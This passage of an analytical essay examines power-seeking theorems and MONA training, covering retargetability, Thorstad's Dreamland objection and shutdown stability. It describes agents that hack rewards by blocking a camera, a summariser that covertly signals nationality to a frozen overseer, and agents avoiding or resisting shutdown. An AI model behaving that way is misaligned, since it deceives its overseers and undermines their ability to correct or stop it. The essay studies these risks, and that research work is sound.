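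The clearest numbers for the neural-network version of Camera Dropbox are in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a follow-up by an independent researcher, Heath (2026). According to result files that the original group released with its code, the ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and scored twice, and it behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of episodes. Heath took these figures from the files and did not repeat the full training runs, so they confirm what the group published but are not an independent replication.

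This evidence is good within its scope, but it covers only one goal in each of three environments built to contain a particular hack. The power-seeking theorems concern most goals in an environment, and nobody has yet counted how many reward functions would lead MONA agents to block the camera. The only test over more than two steps used a toy grid.

### Where the foresight comes from

In theory, a MONA agent can be as far-sighted as any other. Farquhar and colleagues consider an ideal overseer whose approval of an action equals the discounted reward an optimal policy would earn after it. The action's immediate reward plus this approval then equals its Q-value, and they prove that maximizing this sum gives an optimal policy for the original task.

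Optimising one step at a time therefore does not by itself remove any of the tendencies of optimal agents. With ideal approval, the agent would avoid shutdown for every goal for which an optimal agent would. The protection comes from an overseer whose approval departs from the ideal by giving no credit for steps that the overseer does not understand or would not want. If we reshuffle the rewards of distant endings and the overseer's judgements stay the same, the agent's early choices stay the same too, so the agent is not retargetable over those endings. If the overseer adjusts its approval to each new goal, the agent is retargetable again, but only through steps that the overseer endorses.

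The protection also disappears if the approval depends on what actually happens. In the loan setting, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent was still optimising a single step, but it soon learned to convey nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, because the approval now reflected their real consequences. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer's own prediction of how it would finish the task from there. At the other extreme, an overseer plays out the whole task and sees the final reward, which recreates ordinary training.

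In practice, overseers would often be learned models, and Heath tested simple classifiers that estimated whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to the hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything also fails to block cameras, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

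A short horizon does not guarantee good behaviour, even when training works perfectly. MONA removes one reason to carry out a multi-step plan, but an agent may still take the first step for another reason and then be able to take the second. Similarly, at the stop-or-continue fork with γ = 0, continuing is optimal for half of the goals, although the options beyond it do not affect the choice. Policies can also look further ahead than their training did, as when a language model trained to predict the next token writes a coherent paragraph.

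A longer horizon doesn't always lead to higher reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The second agent chooses a path for its larger second reward and then incurs a loss just beyond its horizon. Only an agent that looks all the way to the end is certain to do at least as well as the others.

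The main drawback of MONA is that it discards useful plans along with harmful ones when the overseer can't see their point. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning that move. Farquhar and colleagues thought that watching for reward hacking and correcting it would usually be enough for the systems of early 2025, so they did not recommend MONA for those. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people may no longer be able to judge by their results.

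## How the result depends on what counts as a distinct outcome

At the Pac-Man fork, a patient optimal player survives for two-thirds of goals because two of the three endings are fruits and the third is game over. That share depends on how we divide up the endings. If goals can distinguish only between being alive and being dead, each branch has one ending, and surviving is best for half of goals. Suppose instead that four ghosts stand on the left, and the final screen shows which one the player chose to walk into. If goals can value those four screens differently, the left branch has four endings and the right has two, so dying is best for two-thirds of goals.

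The theorems are correct in each case. They rely on counting outcomes, and the count depends on which differences can affect how well an outcome satisfies a goal.

### The Dreamland problem

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), bases an objection on this dependence. He starts from the main example of Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room has an entrance and two further states, and the agent can't leave a room after entering it. It can stay in either of the further states in the right room, but in only one in the left room. Proposition 6.9 applies, so entering either room beats shutting down for most reward functions.

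Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave but where it can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the visit distributions available there include a copy of those available in either room. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay put in each of them. The same proposition now favours entering Dreamland at every discount rate.

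The effect can be large. Suppose a patient warehouse robot can settle into sorting, sweeping, or any of $k$ Dreamland states, and all the rewards differ. The highest reward is in Dreamland in $k/(k+2)$ of the reshufflings. That fraction is one-third when $k$ is 1, the ordinary shutdown case, four-fifths when $k$ is 8, and 98 per cent when $k$ is 98.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a problem whether or not they accept this result. If they accept it, they must say that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. Designers could then remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland, since an agent that counts sheep forever is about as harmless as one that is switched off. Thorstad had argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that a case for existential risk has to identify a threat that people cannot easily fix.

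Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike Dreamland's states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he thinks it abandons the counting argument. If an agent would treat a large network much as it treats a single shutdown state, we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state.

### What the agent's encoding settles

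Turner had already answered a similar worry in *MDPs are not subjective*. Some people had told him that his results depended on arbitrary modelling choices, since one apparent game-over state might really be a vast number of states that only seem alike to us. He replied that designers fix the number of states when they choose the system's inputs and possible actions. If Pac-Man's input is the game screen, it is false that the encoding splits one game-over screen into five googolplex states. If the encoding did distinguish that many endings, and reward functions could too, Turner accepts that optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die at once.

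This reply works against someone who only relabels the states of an existing environment, but Dreamland is a different environment. Its designers have added states, and the agent's input can show which one it is in. On Turner's own view, most reward functions over those states favour entering Dreamland.

Designers also choose the encoding. If a designer gave a Pac-Man agent an input that registers only "alive" or "dead", the tendency to survive would disappear. Turner agreed with critics that no single encoding is correct. He said that to make a prediction, we need to estimate which encodings people will use and which reward functions they will pair with them.

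Even a known encoding only limits which distinctions a goal could make. A camera can register billions of images, but most differences between them are irrelevant to anything people would want a machine to achieve. The best reply to Thorstad therefore concerns goals rather than states.

### Goals about features

Turner criticized his own theorems on the grounds that nobody could choose a trillion independent rewards for an environment with a trillion states. People reward machines for features they can observe, such as a pellet eaten, a touchdown or a solved Rubik's cube. Most reshufflings of such a reward would scatter high and low values over the states with no simple rule, and designers would be unlikely to specify the results.

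A feature-based goal gives each feature a weight. If $f_i(s)$ is the value of feature $i$ in state $s$, and $w_i$ is its weight, then the reward is

$$R(s) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s).$$

Reshuffling the goal now means reshuffling the weights, while each state keeps its features.

Turner worked out the consequences in a small gridworld. From a start square, the agent can go left, where there are two squares it can settle in, or right, where there are three. If each of the five squares has its own reward and all the rewards differ, the highest reward is on the right in three-fifths of the ways to assign them to squares. In a second version, the agent registers only the shape drawn on each square, with triangles on the left and circles or stars on the right. Two of the three shapes are on the right, so going right is best for two-thirds of the ways to assign three different weights to the shapes. Coding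 features this way makes the tendency for going right to be best slightly stronger.

The tendency is weaker in a second grid, where the features are a square's horizontal and vertical coordinates, measured from the start. Going up leads only to the square at (0, 1), and going right leads to (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1). If each of these four squares had its own reward, going right would be better than going up in three-quarters of the reshufflings. But a goal over coordinates has only two weights, which can be in only two orders. With weights of 1 and 2, right is better in both orders, because the square at (2, 1) scores highest. With weights of 1 and −1, right is better only when the horizontal weight is 1. The guarantee that holds for every orbit is therefore only that right is at least as good as up in half of the orders.

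The guarantee fails in a third grid. The agent can go left to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), or right to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). Right is better if both weights are positive, left is better if both are negative, and swapping the weights changes neither result. So neither side wins for most goals in every orbit. Adding a hundred squares with positive coordinates on the right wouldn't change this, because an agent with two negative weights would still go left.

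A coding can also be too coarse. If it has one feature for being dead and one for being alive, goals over those features split evenly between dying and surviving, however many living states there are. Turner notes that in the same environment, goals over the states themselves might favour survival by a thousand to one or more.

Turner gives a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. Swapping two states and then reading off the features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping the feature labels. The shape grid meets this condition because swapping a triangle square with a circle square changes the feature from triangle to circle, and so does swapping the labels "triangle" and "circle". The third grid fails it. Swapping the square at (−1, −1) with the one at (1, 1) changes both coordinates from −1 to 1, but swapping the two coordinates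 leaves both at −1.

#### Dreamland with features

Suppose the warehouse robot's goals give weights to three features: parcels sorted, floors swept and sheep counted. Every state in Dreamland then has the same reward, because the robot counts sheep in all of them. Dreamland is best in one-third of the orderings, whether it has one state or a million. Shutdown had the same share at the start. Enlarging Dreamland has an effect only if goals can assign different rewards to counting different sheep.

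Counting features instead of states partly answers Thorstad's objection, because it still works if we decide that Dreamland's states are all alike. Dreamland would also be a poor safety device, since it attracts only agents with arbitrary preferences among its states, and a robot built to sort parcels has no reason to go in.

But if we merge similar dream states, we have to merge similar living states too, or the argument will be biased in favour of survival. Turner and colleagues could point to thousands of long-run possibilities for a Pac-Man player who stays alive. Many of those differ only in details that no realistic goal would involve, and if goals depend on only a few features of the screen, the thousands may reduce to a handful.

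Shutdown usually offers a machine one set of feature values, and continuing to run usually offers several, so there is still reason to expect more goals to favour running. But a ratio of a thousand to one requires a thousand differences that goals might plausibly reflect, and the theorems don't specify them. Thorstad is right that this judgement has to come from outside the mathematics. He also doubts that any count of reshuffled goals predicts what a particular system will do, but that is a separate objection.

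The weights that designers are likely to choose can matter more than the number of features. Turner considers an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds when the game ends. If any weight is positive, an agent that pursues this reward well will gather that resource, which requires surviving. If all the weights are negative, the agent does best to throw everything away, and then has no reason to avoid losing. Designers would rarely penalise every resource, so the goals they might actually set could favour survival more strongly than a count of all possible weights suggests. They would favour it less strongly if designers always gave a large weight to obeying a shutdown command.

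### Goals about whole histories

Goals can also depend on details that states leave out. *MDPs are not subjective* quotes an objection about a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the contents of the blog, every sequence of actions leads to a different state. The student's possible futures then form a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and if rewards are independent random draws, every state has the same POWER.

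Turner reached a similar conclusion about goals that assign a separate value to each complete history of actions and observations. In a deterministic environment with the same actions available at every step, every first action leaves open the same number of histories. Swapping the values of histories turns any goal that favours one first action into a goal that favours another, so equally many goals favour each first action. An optimal agent with a random goal of this kind would seem to act aimlessly.

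A small example shows where this result comes from. An agent chooses between two actions at each of three steps, and the first choice is whether to stop or continue. Suppose that after stopping, the agent still picks an action at each remaining step, and the history records these actions even though they have no effect. The two remaining steps then give four histories that begin with stopping and four that begin with continuing. If all eight have different values, stopping is best for exactly half of the reshufflings.

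If the record ends when the agent stops, one history begins with stopping and four still begin with continuing. Continuing is now best in four-fifths of the reshufflings. With ten steps, it would be best in 512 of every 513.

The four-to-four count relies on the strange assumption that a stopped agent goes on choosing. Turner made this point about a log that records an agent's actions even after the agent is destroyed. A security camera wouldn't record such actions, because a destroyed robot can't affect what the camera films. If a machine is really off, it makes more sense to count one history after stopping, and the usual argument for avoiding shutdown then applies.

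A tendency to seek other kinds of power, such as freedom or resources, appears only if goals ignore differences between actions that have the same effects. For example, a robot locked in a cupboard and an identical one free to move around the warehouse can both send the same ten commands to their motors while they are running. Over any number of steps, they therefore have equally many possible sequences of commands. If goals can value each sequence separately, most goals don't favour the free robot.

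#### Leaving out the actions

Turner compared such goals with two others in an example where an agent changes the pixels of a black-and-white image. In a small version, the image has four pixels, all dark at the start, and the agent flips one pixel at each of ten steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, the image freezes and the agent's later actions have no effect. The table compares this with flipping pixel 2 first.

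| What a goal can depend on | Outcomes after freezing | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every action and every image | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| Every image | 1 | 262,144 |
| The last image only | 1 | 8 |

Nine steps remain after the first, each with four possible actions, which gives $4^9 = 262{,}144$ sequences. If goals ignore the actions, all the sequences after freezing produce the same images and count as one outcome. If goals depend only on the last image, the sequences after flipping pixel 2 count as at most eight outcomes, because ten flips always leave an even number of pixels lit and only eight images have an even number lit.

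Every row has the same environment and the same optimal agent. With goals over all the actions and images, freezing the image is as likely to be better as not. With goals over every image, it is almost never better, and with goals over the last image, it is better in one reshuffling out of nine. The last row is closest to the 2021 long-run theorems, which depend only on where the agent ends up.

Turner also notes that goals over single states can behave like goals over histories if the agent observes everything and events could run backwards. Each state then carries a trace of all the actions that led to it, except when several actions have exactly the same effect, as they do once an agent has lost all influence on the world. A description that includes the position of every atom could therefore weaken the tendency to seek power.

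If we allow every goal over histories, optimality also doesn't rule out any behaviour, because any fixed rule is optimal for some goal. For the rule "always step left", we can assign a value of 1 to histories in which the agent always steps left and 0 to the rest. The same construction works for a rule that makes a robot twitch.

### What a heuristic policy can tell apart

Heuristic policies don't assign values to states, so we can't count their outcomes by listing the states of the environment. Turner and Tadepalli allow other ways of counting, since the entries they reshuffle may correspond to states, observations or something else. For a heuristic policy, the relevant differences between outcomes are those that appear in its input and affect what its rule does.

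A Pac-Man player might give a weight to each kind of thing it can see and move towards the one with the highest weight. If it can see only adjacent squares, it chooses at the fork between a ghost on the left and an empty junction on the right. It goes right for one of the two orderings of the weights, however many fruits lie beyond the junction. If it can also see the cherry and the apple, and ignores empty squares, it goes right for two-thirds of the orderings, even though it still doesn't plan.

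A policy has to respond in the same way to states that give it the same input. If all of Dreamland's states look alike to it, they count as one outcome. But the input can also include differences that don't matter. Suppose a program writes a short farewell note before it shuts down, and its goals can value each complete text separately. Each possible note then counts as a separate way of shutting down. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are $10^{30}$ different ten-word notes, so shutdown would have a huge number of outcomes, as Dreamland does when its states are distinguishable. Under a goal that depends only on whether the program finished its task, all these notes would count as one outcome.

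How the text ends also matters, as it does for histories. Critics of Turner's results raised the case of a sales chatbot whose state is everything it and the customer have written. If the chatbot can keep writing after the customer leaves, and the state includes those messages, losing the customer doesn't reduce the number of texts it can produce. With independent random rewards, every state then has the same POWER. If the exchange ends when the customer leaves, keeping the customer talking leaves more texts available, and a tendency to do so appears. Anyone applying the theorems to transcripts of language-model agents must also decide when the text ends.

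When every possible text counts equally as an outcome, most goals give a chatbot no reason to manipulate the customer, but a particular goal still might. For example, a chatbot that aims only to maximise the customer's payments may do best by manipulating the customer.

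## Retargetable training and the networks it produces

The Pac-Man rule "always step left" ignores its goal, so changing the goal cannot redirect it. In machine learning, though, a training process usually produces such rules, and a different reward would often have led to a different one. Turner and Tadepalli use this to extend their theorem to trained networks. They claim that the training process is retargetable and that the policy it produces is power-seeking.

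The targeting parameter θ is now the reward function used in training. The trained policy depends partly on random factors, such as the network's starting weights and the actions it tries during training. The score $f(A\mid\theta)$ is the probability, over this randomness, that a policy trained on θ ends up in $A$. The policy can be a lookup table or a set of reflexes, since Theorem 3.6 does not depend on how a choice comes about.

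Suppose a training process for Pac-Man tries three fixed rules, "walk to the ghost", "walk to the cherry" and "walk to the apple", and keeps the one that earns the most. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, the process keeps a fruit rule in four of the six possible orders. Like "always step left", the rule it keeps doesn't respond to rewards, so if somebody changes them after training, the player still goes to the same ending.

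### A learner with five buttons

Turner and Tadepalli prove retargetability for only one learning algorithm, which is very simple. It has 100 trials in which to choose among the five buttons of Montezuma's Revenge, each of which has a fixed reward. It keeps an estimate of each button's reward and usually presses the button with the highest estimate, but with probability ε (epsilon) it tries one of the others. After each press, it replaces that button's estimate with the reward it just received. When the trials end, training returns a policy that always presses the button with the highest estimate.

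If one button has the highest reward, the learner finds it with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{100}.$$

With ε at 0.1, this is about 92 per cent. If "down" has the highest reward, swapping its reward with another button's nearly always makes the trained policy press that button instead. Training can be retargeted in this way to any of the four other buttons, so at least four times as many reward functions produce a policy that presses something other than "down" as produce one that presses "down".

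The result depends on how much the learner explores. Suppose ε is 0.001, all the rewards are positive, and the learner starts with a slight preference for "down" and an estimate of 0 for the other buttons. In about 90 per cent of runs it never presses another button, whatever the rewards are, so it is almost as insensitive to the rewards as a fixed rule. The proof also assumes that the learner treats the buttons alike when their rewards tie, and an initial preference can make that assumption false.

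Turner and Tadepalli expect the effect of the starting point to fade if training continues long enough. They conjecture that if a procedure converges to one that favours the larger set for most goals, then under "rather mild conditions" the original procedure also favours that set for most goals after finitely many steps. One example is value iteration, which computes optimal values by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Each update shrinks any initial error by a factor of γ. At γ = 0.9, an initial error of 1 falls to about 0.00003 after 100 updates.

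That is negligible for most purposes, but the initial error can still decide the choice when the options differ by less than 0.00003. If goals can make the difference in value between options arbitrarily small, no fixed number of updates is enough for all goals. The conditions would therefore have to set a minimum difference, as they would for the noisy robot with a prior in favour of stopping.

### Leaving the first room

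The rest of the game is harder for a learning algorithm. The player starts in a room full of traps and needs a key to get out. The swords, torches and amulets are in other rooms. Points are so rare that an agent pressing buttons at random may never earn any.

Turner and Tadepalli begin with a perfect planner whose reward depends only on the screen at step 1,000. Some screens can appear only if the player has left the first room, for example because they show another room or an item from outside. If there are $n$ times as many of these screens as other reachable screens, at least $n$ times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. They prove this but do not calculate $n$. The proof also covers a player who leaves, comes back and ends on a screen they could have reached without leaving.

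Few designers would give every screen its own reward, so a second version rewards only the items in the player's inventory at the end, with one weight each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. A player who stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. If the weights are positive and favour staying, swapping the key's weight with any of the other three makes them favour leaving. At least three times as many orderings of positive weights therefore favour leaving as favour staying.

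Both results are about a planner that knows the whole game, but a learning algorithm can respond only to rewards it has received in training. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that trains a network to estimate Q-values from the screen, scored zero in published experiments on this game. It never picked up the first key, which it needed to reach the other items. Its reward in training would therefore be zero whatever weights the designers chose, so it would learn the same behaviour each time, and the designers could not retarget it to leave the first room.

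Now suppose a better algorithm can explore the first room and three more to its right. Its player can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. The argument assumes that the trained policy knows how to get the sword and that all the weights are positive and different. If the policy stays in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, since otherwise the policy would have left to get the sword. Swapping those two weights makes it leave. The key has the higher weight in 12 of the 24 orderings of the weights, so at most half of them produce a policy that stays.

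A perfect planner with access to these four rooms would never stay, because a sword and a key together are worth more than a key alone. The swap matters only for a learner that can fetch either item but sometimes fetches only one.

Go-Explore (2021), which returns to places it has reached and explores from there, solved the game. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable, because it can find more of the possible inventories and remember how to reach them. They did not train it or any other agent on their item rewards, so the evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

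| Process | What is reshuffled | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-button learner | Button rewards | At least 4 to 1 against "down" | Proof, given enough exploration |
| Perfect planner | Rewards for final screens | Leaving favoured in proportion to the number of screens | Proof |
| Perfect planner | Item weights | At least 3 to 1 for leaving | Proof for positive weights |
| DQN | Item weights | Always stays | Inference from published scores |
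| Four-room learner | Item weights | Leaves for at least half of orderings | Informal argument about a hypothetical algorithm |
| Go-Explore | Item weights | More retargetable than DQN | Expectation |
| More capable training in general | Reward function | Most settings produce power-seeking policies | Speculation |

### Does better training mean more retargetable training?

Turner and Tadepalli describe the last claim in the table as speculation. They think impressive training methods are often impressive because they can direct an agent towards many different outcomes. Suppose the reward is 1 for a game's initial state and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If we move the reward to the final state, an algorithm has to find its way through the whole game before it receives any reward. Most algorithms of the time could not do this, so moving the reward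 would not have retargeted them.

They gave the same reason why training agents was not yet dangerous in 2022. Optimal policies already tended to preserve themselves, but the agents of the time could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. On this view, training becomes dangerous as agents become more competent.

Competence is necessary, since no reward can steer an agent to an outcome that training never discovers. The seven decision rules for the warehouse robot did not show this because each robot could reliably reach every outcome on its list. In Montezuma's Revenge, the outcomes an agent can reach depend on the training algorithm.

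But better exploration makes training more retargetable towards the larger set only if the newly discovered outcomes belong to that set. In this game they do, because most of the game lies outside the first room. If a robot explored further and found only new ways to shut down, its training would become more retargetable towards shutdown. We can expect a better learner to behave more like the perfect planner, whichever outcomes that planner reaches under most reward functions.

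Applying the result to advanced real-world agents takes further steps. A capable trained agent may pursue internal goals, and different rewards would have to instil different goals. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change their priorities. They offer this as speculation too. If it is right, their theory predicts that most settings of the reward function would produce power-seeking policies.

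### Reward as reinforcement

The four-rooms argument assumes that a trained policy pursues the highest-reward item it can get. Turner came to think that researchers, himself included, rely too readily on assumptions of this type. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that a capable trained policy does not in general aim at reward. An agent that did would rather get the reward for eating a pizza without eating it than eat the pizza without getting the reward. A later note limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network according to the rewards its actions earned, without building a model of the environment.

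In this kind of training, reward changes the network by strengthening whatever led to the rewarded actions. The resulting policy may pursue reward, some other goal, or no goal at all. Turner has since said that the 2021 paper on optimal policies makes the mistake of treating reward as what agents optimise "super strongly". He thinks the 2022 paper makes this mistake less, partly because it discusses learned policies and partly because he edited it after changing his mind. He also came to see optimal policies as a distraction for alignment research, though he still thinks the 2022 results have a chance of applying to realistic training.

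Theorem 3.6 still applies under this view because it does not depend on why changing θ changes the outcome. Suppose that rewarding swords teaches a network to go right whenever a door opens, and rewarding keys teaches it to climb down and back up. Neither habit involves valuing swords or keys, but swapping the rewards still changes whether the player leaves the room, so training is retargetable in this level.

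In a level with a different layout, going right through open doors might lead away from the sword. The theorem would still apply if the same swaps changed the outcome there, but we can no longer tell from the rewards whether they do, so someone would have to train the networks to find out. Treating reward as reinforcement instead of as a goal therefore doesn't change the mathematics, but it makes the theorem's conditions harder to check outside the training environment.

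### Other training runs and other tasks

When the claim is about training, "most goals" means most of the reward functions that engineers could have used. Each would require a separate training run, and only one of these runs happens. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) similarly describes the 2022 results as generic tendencies across possible goals that do not establish facts about any fixed agent. After training, the weights stay the same and the network no longer receives a reward, so the fact that its training was retargetable does not mean that anyone can now redirect it.

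"Most goals" could also mean most of the tasks in a single training run, since engineers often train one network on many tasks. Training could then reinforce a habit of keeping going, even in a network that does no planning. The retargetability theorems do not prove this inference, but a simple model shows how it could work.

Suppose a warehouse robot trains equally often on $k+1$ tasks, each worth a reward of 1. In one of them it earns the reward by stopping. In each of the other $k$ it must keep running and do a particular job. When it decides whether to stop, it can't tell which task it has, so it keeps running with the same probability $q$ every time. Once running, it does the right job with probability $s$. Its average reward is

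$$q\,\frac{ks}{k+1} + (1-q)\,\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Average reward increases with $q$, the probability of running, whenever $s$ is greater than $1/k$, the chance of getting the job right by guessing. With two running jobs and $s$ at 0.9, running earns 0.6 on average and stopping earns 0.33. Policy-gradient training then pushes $q$ towards 1, although stopping is the right choice for a third of the tasks. The robot doesn't need to represent its future for this to happen, because training only strengthens the choice that earned reward more often.

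A robot that can read its task could learn to stop for one task and keep running for the others. The habit would then matter mostly when the task is unclear or new, where it would act like the priors described earlier, this time in favour of running. Which habit the robot learns depends on the mix of tasks. If 60 per cent rewarded stopping, the same training would teach it to stop. The number of possible outcomes matters only through its effect on which tasks the engineers include.

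*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a related argument that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, but it concerns policies that plan. These policies predict that their supervisors would penalise bad behaviour, so they behave well while it benefits them, and the reward strengthens the misaligned goals behind their good behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested whether a habit of continuing can develop without such planning. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some Q-learners learned to cooperate, which shows that trial and error can favour delayed reward without planning, but those agents could not shut down. A direct test would train networks on mixes of tasks that differ only in how often stopping is the better choice, then give them unfamiliar tasks in which they can stop.

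### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind consider how a trained agent might behave in a new situation. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, in the form of a reward function that may differ from the one the engineers used. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions in training were optimal.

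One example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's training behavior therefore fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end." When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it never visited in training, from which it can't reach any training state. One action there is certain to shut it down, and others lead to further states. Suppose our robot trained in one warehouse and now starts work in another. Its behavior in the old warehouse didn't depend on the rewards in the new one, so we can reshuffle the new warehouse's rewards and the goal will still fit the training.

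The bound in Theorem 2 of their paper depends on the number of recurrent states in the new region, meaning states the agent can keep returning to. If the agent accepts shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a recurrent state makes it avoid shutdown. With $n$ suitable recurrent states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown or leave it indifferent.

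A recurrent state is suitable if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than 1. A state where the agent can stay for good is suitable if the agent can reach it within 22 steps at γ = 0.9, or within 459 at γ = 0.99. A higher discount rate can therefore make more states suitable and raise the guaranteed share.

The requirement is so mild because the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose shutdown is worth 10, sorting is worth 2 at every step, and γ is 0.9. Sorting from the next step onwards earns a discounted total of 20, so the robot keeps running. In the model used by Turner and colleagues, a terminal state gives its reward at every step, so shutdown would be worth 100. A one-time reward makes sense if a goal gives credit only for what the machine does while it runs, but less sense if the goal is for the machine to be off.

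The theorem also requires that no reward is negative. If the robot received a reward of −1 for every step it kept running and 0 for shutting down, it would do best to shut down, and swapping two rewards would not necessarily change that.

The paper also implicitly assumes that no action the agent could have taken in training, but didn't, leads to the states whose rewards we swap. Suppose the old warehouse had a door to the new one that the robot never used. If a swap gave the new warehouse a very high reward, going through the door would have been optimal in training, and the robot's actual behaviour would not have been. The new reward function would therefore lie outside the compatible set.

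The result also relies on giving every new state its own reward. But goals that depend on features carry over from one building to the other. Suppose the robot learned in training to obey a stop command even when this meant missing a delivery. Its weight on obeying must then be large enough to explain this. Reshuffling the weights could make them inconsistent with the training behaviour, so the permutations the theorem needs may not be available. The theorem is therefore least informative when training teaches an agent something general about shutdown.

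Krakovna and Kramar list several of these assumptions themselves and hope that others will relax them. Clark writes that the result "moves the idealization" from optimality to training-compatibility and does not remove it. That is fair, but the theorem still assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal, both in training and in the new state. It therefore does not cover a network that has only habits and no learned goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that convergence on power predicts less about agents with preferences over their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. A reward function over states cannot express that aversion unless the states record what the agent did.

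### When a network that shuts down keeps doing so

In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) proved two results about whether an agent that shuts down would still do so if its surroundings changed slightly. Only one of the results assumes that the agent is close to optimal.

That result uses a bisimulation metric to measure how similar two environments are. Two states are close under this metric if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads to states that are also close. Suppose that in one environment every policy within ε of optimal shuts down after at most $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down after at most $N+1$ steps on average (Theorem 5.7). The theorem assumes that the reward function is known and that no other state in the new environment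 is too similar to shutdown.

The last condition excludes what Gunter and colleagues call playing dead. They add a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown, except that one action there gives the agent a tiny chance of returning to work. If that chance were one in a million per step, the agent would lie still for a million steps on average before starting again. The new environment is extremely close to the old one, yet no near-optimal policy ever shuts down for good. This shows that the condition is necessary, but it doesn't show an agent choosing to deceive anyone, because in the formal construction every route that used to end in shutdown now ends in the look-alike, and no policy could reach real shutdown.

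The other result applies to a fixed policy and assumes neither optimality nor a reward function, so it can cover a heuristic policy. Gunter and colleagues have language models in mind. A state is an embedding, the list of numbers that represents an input inside the network, together with facts about the world that the model doesn't have access to. An action is a token, and the policy is the network's output probabilities. Small changes to the environment may shift the embeddings or the probabilities of what happens next.

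Gunter and colleagues prove that a small enough change cannot make the policy much less likely to shut down eventually, and they limit how fast that probability can fall (Theorem 6.5). However, even a tiny change can make eventual shutdown much more likely. If an agent that never shuts down is given a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down at each step, it is certain to stop eventually. But it will still run for a million steps on average, and it may resist people's attempts to stop it in the meantime. Eventual shutdown is therefore a weak standard of safety, as Gunter and colleagues acknowledge.

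The limit on the fall may also be too loose to use. It depends on λ, the largest eigenvalue of the transition probabilities among the states that can still lead to shutdown, which is close to 1 when the agent takes a long time to stop. For one shutdown state, the probability can fall by up to

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

times the size of the change. With λ at 0.99 the multiplier is 10,100, so a change of size 0.0001 already allows the probability to fall from 1 to 0. The size of the change in turn includes the shift in the embeddings multiplied by half the number of states, and a language model can meet an enormous number of inputs. Gunter and colleagues concede that the changes their theorems permit may be impractically small. They suggest experiments to find out whether behaviour is stable beyond what they can prove.

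The result assumes a fixed network, so it does not cover further training. Gunter and colleagues suggest that case as future work, measuring the change by the divergence between a language model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. They also expect their method to become harder to apply as models improve, because a more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two will be further apart even when the inputs look alike to people. Researchers could at least detect this by measuring the distance between embeddings.

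## Whether a count of possible goals predicts what one system will do

The theorems show that continuing to run is best for four of the six reshufflings of a warehouse robot's goal, but the robot has only one goal or one set of habits. Forecasting its behavior from this count requires assigning a probability to each of the six goals. The usual forecast, that the robot will probably keep running, treats them as equally probable.

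Turner and colleagues wrote that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems. But they added that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They thought it might still be hard to find members of an orbit that don't encourage the harmful kind of power-seeking. The theorems can't show how hard, because they count the members without accounting for how designers choose among them.

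Replacing optimality with retargetability doesn't make a count of possible goals predict what one system will do. Theorem 3.6 assumes less about the agent, but it still counts every member of an orbit once. Krakovna and Kramar's result does the same with a narrower set of goals, those that fit the training.

### Giving the six goals different weights

Suppose the robot's designers want to be able to switch it off, and they usually give it a goal that ranks stopping first. Each of the two goals that put 10 on stopping then has a probability of 0.4, and each of the other four has a probability of 0.05. Running is still best for four of the six goals, so the theorem still holds, but an optimal robot keeps running with a probability of only 0.2.
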